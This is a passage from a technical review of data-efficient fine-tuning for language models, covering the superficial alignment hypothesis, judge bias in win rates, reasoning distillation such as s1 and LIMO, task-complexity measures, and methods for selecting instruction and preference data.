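How superficial alignment looks depends on the task. URIAL brought a base model close to its aligned version in GPT-4's grades, but it hardly improved the same model's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Across the 7B and 13B models, retraining the output layer recovered all of the safety gain, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. Refusing a harmful request often takes only a different opening, and the retrained layer copied the first ten or so tokens of a response almost perfectly.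 It did worse on later tokens, where the arithmetic happens.

Training on LIMA's examples, few of which are refusals, made the base model more harmful, while URIAL's prompt, which includes a single example of a refusal, made it much safer.

### Accuracy keeps rising after format has settled

Raghavendra and colleagues tested directly whether a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on training sets of increasing size, from 100 examples to 10,000 or more where the data allowed. The tasks were mathematics, coding, following instructions, and questions that require combining two facts. Each has a standard test that does not depend on a judge's preferences.

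Accuracy kept rising with more examples, and the researchers described it with a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy in percent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66. The formula gives an accuracy of 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500, the full training set. Every tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. For the same model on coding, b was 23.43, so a tenfold increase multiplies accuracy by only 1.10.

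The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the formula. Each curve is fitted to about five dataset sizes, too few to distinguish a power law from other curves that climb and flatten. The formula also can't hold beyond about 280,000 examples, where it predicts more than 100% accuracy. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the rise, since the team found a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems.

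To see what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort each model's wrong answers by type of error. The mathematics training solutions all used the same format, a series of smaller questions with their answers followed by a separator and the final number. Llama-3 models learned this format from about 100 examples, and format errors then levelled off. Reasoning and calculation errors kept falling at 1,000 examples and again with the full training set. Because the answers already looked right after 100 examples, someone who only glanced at them might think the model had finished improving.

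A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the extra examples only brought out an ability the model already had. The accuracy curves cannot show whether this is true, because accuracy would rise under both explanations. Either way, a team that stopped at 100 examples would have a much worse model.

The curves do support the view that pretraining matters a lot. In separate fits for models of different sizes, Llama-3-70B reaches 53% on GSM8K with 100 examples, and Llama-3-8B would need about 2,500 to match it. If a team can afford to run the larger model, switching to it may be worth more than collecting 25 times as many examples for the smaller one.

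Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether knowledge can come only from pretraining. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on those questions and their answers, it answered 65% correctly, so it had memorised many of the new facts. It answered only 37% correctly when it had to recall a new fact and then take one more step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023. A model that had first trained on 2,700 question-and-answer examples about older facts reached 55% on these questions. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge, and earlier training in reasoning seems to make that knowledge more useful. With only 100 questions of each kind, these percentages could easily be off by several points.

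### When the judge prefers wrong answers

In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems with solutions. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA-trained model got 14.7% right and the mathematics-trained model 46.5%. The researchers then had GPT-4o compare the two models' test answers, using the judging instructions from the LIMA study. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's answer 0.24% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, it preferred neither.

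If GPT-4o judged the same answers that the accuracy test scored, it often preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The mathematics-trained model was right and the LIMA-trained model was wrong on at least 46.5 − 14.7 = 31.8% of the problems. The LIMA-trained model won all but 15.6% of the comparisons, so GPT-4o must have preferred its wrong answer to a right one on at least 31.8 − 15.6 = 16.2% of the problems.

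The likely reason is style. GSM8K solutions are terse, and the mathematics-trained model learned to write tersely too. Training on LIMA's data produces long, conversational explanations, which a judge may find more helpful if it doesn't check the arithmetic.

Accuracy and win rate favored the same model on questions that require combining two facts. The LIMA-trained model answered 21% of these questions correctly and won 20% of comparisons, while the model trained for the task answered 36% correctly and won 57%. Win rate can therefore rank models in the same order as accuracy or in the opposite order, and readers can't tell which from the win rate alone.

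This affects every claim about small budgets that relies on win rates. If a judge responds mainly to style, and a model learns style from about 100 examples, the win rate may level off while accuracy could still improve a lot. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that more labels are useless. Likewise, the number of labels each method needs to reach a 70% win rate could measure only how quickly it teaches the preferred style. Preference training carries the same risk, since win rates can rise while benchmark scores fall.

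The GSM8K result is a strong reason to test accuracy separately. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to detect a gap as large as 14.7% versus 46.5%, and a team can reuse them for every model it trains. GSM8K is an extreme case, though, because one model had learned an unusually bare format and the judge was a language model. The result also does not show that people were wrong to like LIMA's answers, most of which were to questions with no single correct answer.

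### Reasoning from a thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two projects reported strong results in mathematics with about a thousand examples, although the power law suggests that so few should leave a model far from its best.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions, each with a long worked solution in which the writer tries ideas, checks them and corrects mistakes. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The team also controlled how long the model reasons before it answers, a technique they call budget forcing. Their software either cuts the reasoning off at a limit or adds the word "Wait" when the model is about to finish, so that it continues.

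| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | starting model | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1-32B with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| r1-distill, from DeepSeek | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, MATH500 is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions. On MATH500, s1 came within about a point of a model trained on 800 times as many solutions. On AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, it was 16 points behind. Small differences on the 2024 AIME mean little because it has only 30 problems, and 16 points is about five of them.

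*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) separates the recipe's fine-tuning on long solutions from its other parts, the limit on length and the added "Wait". Only the fine-tuning uses examples, and it accounts for most of the improvement in the table. In one of Muennighoff and colleagues' tests, adding "Wait" twice raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 53.3%, or by one problem, and left MATH500 unchanged.

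The thousand solutions came from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, rather than from people. The model trained on them scored 56.7% on AIME, close to Gemini's 60.0%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that a successor called s1.1 used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead. Muennighoff and colleagues describe s1.1 as the better model. DeepSeek had trained R1 by reinforcement learning on millions of samples. These projects show that someone can pass on a reasoning style cheaply once another developer has paid to create it, but not that 1,000 solutions written by people would work as well.

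The team also collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer them all, though it used only a thousand of the solutions. To choose them, it removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favoring long solutions. Training on the entire pool gave 53.3% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the selected thousand. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so this test could have missed a large benefit from more data.

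An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the thousand solutions as correct. In the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026), a member of the team, concludes that fine-tuning taught the model patterns of reasoning rather than correct answers. Yang argues that the pretrained model could already reason, and that pretraining sets the limit on what later training can achieve.

The wrong solutions are good evidence that the model was not simply learning mathematics from the examples. But s1 can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because its starting model had already been through alignment and scored 84.0% on MATH500 before it saw any of the thousand solutions. "Format" also has an unusual meaning here. A long solution gives the model more computation before it answers, so changing the format can directly improve its ability to solve problems.

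Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIMO* that a few examples suffice if pretraining has supplied the necessary knowledge and the examples show the model how to use it in long, detailed reasoning. After training on 817 mathematics problems, they reported 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on the MATH benchmark. Earlier fine-tuned models had reached 6.5% and 59.2% with about 100 times as much data. The comparison therefore involves the kind of solutions used for training as well as the number of examples. The team selected the 817 problems from tens of millions of candidates, keeping those that strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed to solve.

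Lin and colleagues' token test has produced mixed results for reasoning models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* to compare a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with several 1.5-billion-parameter models. The tokens that differed were again mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", and many came at the start of a sentence. But the differences did not fade over the course of a response. When the small model had no reasoning training, the share of differing tokens fell to about 20% and then rose again to about 30%. The researchers conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions. The large gap in model size may explain some of the mismatch, but probably not all of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1 matched the large one much more closely.

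### How much information adaptation adds

Supporters of the hypothesis have cited small training sets, small changes to a model's parameters and short prompts as evidence. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these on one scale, the number of bits of information someone must add to a pretrained model before it performs a task well.

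Their definition starts with a task T, which consists of a range of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A computer program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches it:

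C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that had to solve word problems with no outside help would probably be very long, since it would need to handle both English and arithmetic. Conditional complexity allows the program to use a pretrained model, whose parameters θ do not count towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits can use it to reach the score δ, that is, if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that pretrained models are adaptable to many useful and complex tasks with a small b and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the whole trade-off between program length and score rather than say how small b or how high δ must be. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off but makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

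Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it, so the researchers built many and kept the shortest. Some contain a prompt with a few examples. Others contain training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them, or a small set of already trained extra parameters. The length includes the program's own script but not standard software libraries.

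The model itself compresses any text in the program. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes up very little space.

A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph) raised the accuracy of OLMo3-32B, an open pretrained model, to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest programs were prompts. If this one was too, its script took 3,704 bits, which left about 650 bits for the compressed examples.

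Further gains required much longer programs. The same model reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits, so six more percentage points took a program roughly 275 times as long. OLMo3-7B reached its best score at about 5 million bits. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about the size of the entire model, so a program of that length can replace every parameter.

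These results fit the rising curves that Raghavendra and colleagues found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that a few examples often don't bring a model to its best score, which is why their definition includes δ. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "superficial" should describe a model that gets most of the way to its best score with very little added information, or only one that reaches that score.

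Vergara-Browne and colleagues disagree more sharply with Chen and colleagues, and see no reason to count a change as superficial only if the output layer can copy it. When they retrained only the output layer of OLMo3-7B, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate. Output layers are large, and the one in Llama-2-7B has about 131 million parameters, or some 2 billion bits. Chen and colleagues' experiment shows where in a model a change can happen, while task complexity measures how much information the change requires. The experiment's finding that the output layer alone can't supply the missing arithmetic still stands, but it doesn't mean that a lot of information was missing.

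The new measure also helps explain why s1 succeeded with an instruction-tuned model. After SmolLM3 and OLMo3-7B went through their developers' full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further benefit, because this training had already made good performance easy to reach. Part of this effect may come from familiarity with GSM8K, since the developers had included its training questions in post-training.

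### Why few bits can still mean many labels

Program length doesn't measure the work needed to find the program. In the GSM8K experiments, the researchers could use MetaMath, a training set of 395,000 examples. When they trained extra parameters on all of it, only the parameters counted towards the program's length. For instruction following, they had another model write up to ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts and kept 37,000 that passed automatic checks. This work adds bits to the program's length only if the final program contains the examples themselves.

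The choice of a prompt can take few bits to record but many labelled questions to make. Suppose a team writes 1,024 candidate prompts and keeps the best. Recording which one it kept takes only 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but the team has to score every candidate on questions with known answers. With 100 such questions, the measured accuracy of a prompt whose true accuracy is 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the top-scoring prompt may have won by luck. The team would need many more labelled questions to choose reliably, and these would not make the chosen prompt any longer.

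Bits don't measure the annotator's effort either. A doctor might spend an hour checking a short answer about drug doses. If the model already gave most of the words in that answer a high probability, the answer compresses to very few bits, but the team still has to pay for the hour.

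## Choosing a small part of an existing dataset

A team that can't pay for many new examples can start with published ones. OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of mostly machine-written guides and chats, has more than 1 million items. The mixture of demonstrations used to train Tülu 3, an open model, has 939,000. After LIMA reported good results from 1,000 hand-curated examples, many researchers tried to automate the curation. Their methods score every item in a pool and keep the few thousand with the highest scores.

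Such selection reduces annotation only if a team can compute the score before it pays for the answer or the label.

### Quality, diversity and relevance

An example is high quality if its response is correct, complete and clear. A set of examples is more diverse when it covers more kinds of request, and more relevant when it is more similar to the task the model will be used for.

Suppose a charity is choosing a thousand examples to train a model that advises tenants. Accurate answers that are all about recovering a deposit would have quality and relevance but little diversity. Accurate answers about chess, cooking and physics would have quality and diversity but no relevance. Examples covering deposits, repairs, rent and evictions would have diversity and relevance but poor quality if half the answers were wrong.

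AlpaGasus, a 2023 method, scored quality by having GPT-3.5 grade each item of the Alpaca dataset from 1 to 5, and kept the items with the highest grades. A simpler rule keeps the longest responses, on the assumption that long answers are more thorough. Another 2023 score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), treats hard examples as the valuable ones. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, give it as a ratio of two losses:

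IFD(Q, A) = s(A|Q) / s(A)

Here s(A|Q) is the average of −log P over the tokens of answer A when the model has read the instruction Q, and s(A) is the same average when it has not. The ratio is near 0 when the instruction makes the answer easy to predict and near 1 when the instruction hardly helps. The losses below are invented.

| Candidate | s(A\|Q) | s(A) | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Australia?", answered "Canberra" | 0.3 | 6.0 | 0.05 |
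| A request for a lentil soup recipe, with the recipe | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| A request for a limerick about a tax inspector, with the limerick | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| "Summarize the article below", with a summary but no article | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.96 |

With a budget of two examples, the rule selects the limerick and the summary. The summary scores highest because its prompt is broken, a flaw that a grader like the one in AlpaGasus would probably detect. IFD also doesn't measure diversity. If the pool held 50 similar limericks with scores around 0.80, the rule would select all of them before the soup example.

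Methods that score diversity usually rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. DiverseEvol, for example, picks the candidates farthest from their nearest neighbor among the items already chosen. If a dataset contained 50 limericks, it would choose one and leave the other 49 until it had taken almost everything else. DEITA combines quality with diversity by grading all the items and skipping any too similar to those already kept.

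LESS, a 2024 method, scores items by their relevance to a target task and needs a few examples of that task. After a short round of training, it computes a compressed gradient for every item in the pool and every target example. A gradient describes how each of the model's parameters should change to reduce the loss on an example. LESS then measures the cosine similarity between each item's gradient and each target example's gradient. The similarity is 1 if training on the two would move the model in the same direction, and 0 if the directions are unrelated. LESS selects the items with the highest similarity.

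### Tests against random choice

A selection method is worth running only if it beats random choice, which takes almost no effort. Xia and colleagues tested six methods that don't rely on a stronger model. They used each method to select 10,000 items from OpenHermes 2.5 and another 10,000 from about 440,000 English conversations in WildChat, a dataset of real users' chats with ChatGPT. They then fine-tuned two models on each selection and on five random draws of the same size. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

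| Training data | Llama3-8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Llama3-8B, WildChat | Qwen2-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 51.6–54.0 | 57.0–59.3 | 52.8–54.4 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 58.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 59.6 | 52.1 | 59.7 |
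| ZIP | 52.9 | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.5 |
| Whole pool | 57.2 | 59.7 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

SelectIT has language models rate each item and favors confident ratings. The cross-entropy rule keeps the items the model predicts worst, and ZIP keeps those that a compression program shrinks least.

No method had a statistically significant advantage over random choice. But the significance test could easily have missed a small advantage, because it compared scores across benchmarks whose typical scores differ by tens of points. Ranking each result against the five random draws is more informative. If selection made no difference, about four of the 24 results would beat all five draws and about four would fall below all five. Instead, five beat them all and ten fell below them all, so these methods were more likely to hurt than help.

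In this experiment, the researchers gave LESS 1,000 random items from the pool as its target examples, so its scores do not measure how well it works for a known task.

Xia and colleagues improved the cross-entropy rule by making its selection more varied. They grouped OpenHermes into clusters of similar items and took the highest-scoring items from each, which raised performance by about five points with Llama3-8B and three with Qwen2-7B. Performance still only came close to the average for randomly selected data.

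Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, tested whether a selection method that does best in one setting also does best in others. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations, using four pools of 15,000 to 196,000 items, budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 items, and four benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, only DEITA beat random choice throughout, and it lost nearly 15% of its lead between 5,000 and 10,000 items. On Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks, IFD was the best method at 5,000 items and the worst at 10,000. A team that chose its method from a 5,000-item trial on Dolly would therefore have picked the worst one for a 10,000-item budget.

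The scores do contain some information. Diddee and Ippolito also sampled at random from only the items that no method had chosen, and the resulting models usually did worse than all the others. The methods evidently leave out some poor items, but this isn't enough to beat an ordinary random sample reliably.

A much larger pool gives a selector more good items to find, but also more ways to choose badly. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose 10,000 items for each of seven tasks, first from 200,000 candidates and then from 5.8 million. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection and averaged the results across tasks.

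| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2 embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| GTR embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

IFD, the NV-Embed-v2 embeddings and both perplexity rules got worse with the larger pool. GTR, an older and smaller embedding model, improved by four points, as did RDS+, which builds its embeddings from the internal states of a pretrained language model. Both clearly beat random choice there. The team didn't have enough computing power to run LESS, which would have needed gradients for all 5.8 million items.

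The comparison favored RDS+, LESS and the two embedding methods, which could use tens to hundreds of examples from each target task, while IFD and perplexity used none. Those examples could account for most of the difference. The figures for random choice are averages of three runs and the others come from one, so gaps of a point mean little.

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that difficulty alone is a poor guide to which examples to keep. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five difficulty scores on three multiple-choice datasets with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, keeping between 1% and 75% of the data. Random choice was often the best method. To find out why, they clustered each dataset and measured how much each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random subsets always differed least. Larger differences went with lower accuracy,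 with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. Subset size may explain part of this correlation, since larger subsets resemble the full dataset more closely and also train better models.

Pandia and colleagues then built a selector that uses only coverage, taking one item from each of many clusters. On the single-subject datasets, it did about as well as random choice. On the Tülu 3 mixture, where the largest sources dominate a random sample, it beat every other method when selecting a small percentage of the data.

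The controlled experiment in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a smaller benefit from selection. The team scored 62,562 reasoning examples by how well structured they were and trained on the top 15,607. They had predicted that this subset would beat a random sample by more than two points. Training on it gave an average score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for a random sample of the same size and 69.5 for the whole set.

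*H-MSAE* (2026) is a counterexample. Its method chooses 50,000 of the 939,000 Tülu 3 examples by combining quality grades with coverage of many concepts, and this subset beat both a random choice and the full set at all three scales tested. Like the clustering result, this result came from a large and unbalanced mixture.

### Why the early gains shrank

Early papers usually compared their selection with the full dataset, which turned out to be easy to beat. In *RICo*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on the 52,000 Alpaca examples and on subsets of them. Training on the full set gave an average score of 37.95 across 12 benchmarks, compared with 40.42 for the AlpaGasus selection, 40.65 for the DEITA selection and 40.52 for a random subset. Nearly all of the apparent benefit of AlpaGasus and DEITA therefore came from using less of a weak dataset. The team's own method,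 which tests whether showing the model an example helps it with other tasks, reached 43.37.

Alpaca was also unusually easy to select from. One model wrote all of it by one procedure, so a method could rank its items by quality without losing much variety. In a mixed dataset, the same ranking can select mostly one kind of item. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD and perplexity each favored particular sources, and Xia and colleagues found that the instructions IFD picked from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens. Very short texts can get extreme scores for reasons unrelated to their value.

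Many early results also depended on one or two benchmarks. In another experiment, Ivison and colleagues used each method to choose 326,000 items for all seven tasks at once. The IFD selection scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 43.2 for balanced random choice. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, IFD scored 17.0 and balanced random choice scored 87.9. A paper that reported only AlpacaEval would have shown IFD far ahead and missed its poor result on SQuAD. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports a milder conflict between benchmarks, in which IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost to it on BBH, a set of reasoning problems.

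Judges that favor long answers give inflated scores to any method that selects long responses, because models trained on them also write long answers. Diddee and Ippolito used a length-adjusted win rate. But selecting long examples can also improve results on tests that don't reward length. On such tests, when Xia and colleagues selected by length within each cluster, Llama3-8B scored 56.2 with OpenHermes and 55.5 with WildChat, above every random draw. Qwen2-7B didn't improve. The researchers suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts.

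Many papers left out the cost of selection. Diddee and Ippolito priced it at the rental rate for eight graphics processors. Computing IFD for the 52,000 Alpaca items cost $111 and running DEITA cost $34, while training on the entire dataset cost $15.60. Grading with GPT-3.5, as in AlpaGasus, was cheaper at $12.66. If training cost rises in proportion to the number of examples, grading Alpaca and then training on 10,000 items would cost $15.66, six cents more than training on the entire dataset. A team usually can't recover the cost of selection when it trains a single small model, but it can spread that cost by training many models on the same subset.

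### Where selection still pays

Selection works best when a team knows what the model will be used for. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) fine-tuned models for mathematics, code or science on 8,000 examples from a pool of 80,000. Scores rose by an average of 4.6 points with random selection, 6.8 with LESS and 8.8 with the paper's own method. On school mathematics, the 8,000 examples chosen by that method gave 76.0% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the whole pool. On code, however, the whole pool gave better results.

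Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested how far such gains extend in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for five target tasks on 500 to 10,000 examples from the Tülu 2 mixture. LESS was clearly the best on three tasks and RDS+ on mathematics. Random selection often did worse at the smallest budgets but caught up as budgets grew. One likely reason is that a selector picks the closest matches first, so each further example is less relevant.

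Results also depend on how a method uses its similarity scores. A simple rule scores each candidate by its highest similarity to any target example and keeps the top scorers, but most of these may then resemble only a few typical target examples. Round-robin selection takes the best match for each target example in turn, so it also covers unusual requests. Nayak and colleagues found that round-robin selection worked better at small budgets and that the simple rule did poorly on three of the five tasks.

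Neither finding held everywhere. On a newer pool called Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and ordinary embeddings matched or beat LESS, and no way of using the scores was consistently best. In some settings, fine-tuning didn't improve the model, whichever examples were selected. LESS also takes a lot of compute, though the team found that a model with only 135 million parameters could be used to choose examples for much larger ones.

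Selecting data with poorly chosen target examples can be worse than choosing at random. Ivison and colleagues tried using questions from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, as targets instead of examples from their seven tasks. With the Tülu 2 pool, this worked nearly as well, scoring 50.4 instead of 50.9. With the Tülu 3 pool, it scored 67.3, more than seven points below random choice. A few dozen real requests from a team's own users are a safer target than a public benchmark.

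The other good reason to select is that the pool contains many bad answers. If 30% of them are wrong or cut off, a random 10,000 will contain about 3,000 bad ones, and selecting for coverage won't remove them. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares selections of 10,000 items from three pools and finds the largest gains on the noisier pools. On a pool of step-by-step solutions, its method beat training on the whole pool by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.3 with Qwen2.5. Simple checks for empty answers, missing attachments and duplicates are a sensible start, and a team can then sample at random from what remains.

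### Filtering preference pairs by margin

Preference pairs need different selection scores because each has two responses and a label. Most filters use a margin, the difference between the rewards of the two responses. The margin is explicit if the rewards come from a separate reward model, and implicit if they are DPO rewards, β log(π/π₀).

Researchers disagree about which margins to keep. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They argue that DPO learns most from these pairs. The strength of a DPO update is proportional to σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.05 at a margin of 3, where the model already gives the chosen response a much higher reward. They kept 10% of each of four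 datasets and trained a model on the result. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Dataset | Random 10% | 10% with smallest margins | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat random ones by about one point on each of the four datasets. The comparison with the full dataset is again misleading, since on Skywork even a random tenth of the pairs beat the full set. When the team trained reward models instead, the selected pairs still beat random ones on all four datasets but beat the full dataset on only one.

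Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed margin, starting with the most negative, where the scoring model rates the response that the annotator rejected furthest above the one they chose. Some of these pairs will correct the model's mistakes, and others will be mislabelled.

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairs with the largest margins to avoid label errors. If two responses are nearly equal, a little noise can reverse the label, and training on many reversed labels pushes the model's learned preferences towards zero. The method turns each margin into a probability that the label is right and combines the probabilities from different sources. If two sources both give 0.9, the combined value is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.99. If they give 0.9 and 0.2, it falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69, so a pair needs support from both sources to rank highly. Models trained on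 the top 10% of UltraFeedback scored 3 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than models trained on the full dataset.

The two rules give opposite advice about the same kind of pair, and both improved results on UltraFeedback. They solve different problems: a small margin can mean that the model still has something to learn, or that the label is unreliable. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two ideas in a score they call alignment potential:

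alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

A pair's alignment potential is high when a reward model scores its two responses very differently and the model in training does not yet do so. Taking the absolute values of both differences protects against some labelling errors. In one example from the paper, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 while the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. A signed score would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average signed score, and the mislabelled pair would rank near the top. The absolute version gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below its average of 1.3. In a preliminary test with two models, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential gave better results than training on a random 40%.

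The best difficulty may also depend on model size. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranks pairs by validation loss, the loss of a model that has not trained on them, and keeps the half that suits the model's capacity. This selection clearly beat several other alignment methods on three benchmarks, and larger models benefited from harder pairs than smaller models did. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% helped only marginally, so most of those pairs were probably difficult rather than mislabelled.

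### Preference variance

All the margin filters except alignment potential need to know which response won. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, instead score a prompt before anyone has compared its responses. They sample several responses from the model and have a reward model score them. The scores give a predicted probability that each response would beat each other one, and preference variance (PVar) measures how far these probabilities lie from an even split:

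PVar(x) = average over all pairs i ≠ j of [ σ(r(yᵢ) − r(yⱼ)) − ½ ]²

If a prompt has only two responses and their rewards differ by 0.2, the predicted probability is 0.55 and PVar is 0.0025. If the rewards differ by 3, the probability is 0.95 and PVar is 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.25. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low PVar because the model answers it similarly each time. A request for help with hacking a computer has a high PVar because the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies.

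Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a DPO update for a prompt can't exceed a constant times the cube root of the prompt's PVar. Prompts with very low PVar therefore change the model little. Prompts with high PVar may also produce small updates, because the result sets only an upper limit. The limit is also loose, since reducing PVar from 0.20 to 0.0025, a factor of about 80, lowers it by a factor of only about four.

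For each of two datasets, they trained two models separately on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, a random half and the lowest half. The highest half beat the random half on length-controlled win rate in all four cases, by 0.2 to 3.4 points. A reward model chose the winning and losing responses, so these results show that the prompts were useful but not that human labels for them would have been.

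Another of their tests looks closer to a small annotation budget. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. They did not train on a random 10% for comparison, and a random 10% can also match a full dataset. They describe the UltraFeedback labels as human, but Qi and colleagues list the dataset as synthetic, with automatic scores deciding which response won.

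### Scores available before labelling

For demonstrations, labelling here means writing the response.

| Score | What a team needs first | Available before labelling? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance between prompts | prompts | yes |
| Language-model grade, response length or IFD | prompts and written responses | no |
| LESS | prompts, written responses and target examples | no |
| Chosen-minus-rejected margin | labelled pairs | no |
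| Validation loss on pairs | labelled pairs | no |
| Alignment potential | unlabelled pairs, a reward model and the model in training | yes |
| Preference variance | prompts, sampled responses and a reward model | yes |

A "no" means the score can save training time but not annotation. If a team has 5,000 unanswered questions from users and money for 500 answers, it can't use IFD or LESS to choose which ones to answer. It can instead cluster the questions by their embeddings and take one from each cluster. Pandia and colleagues clustered prompts together with their answers, so their results are only indirect evidence for clustering prompts alone.

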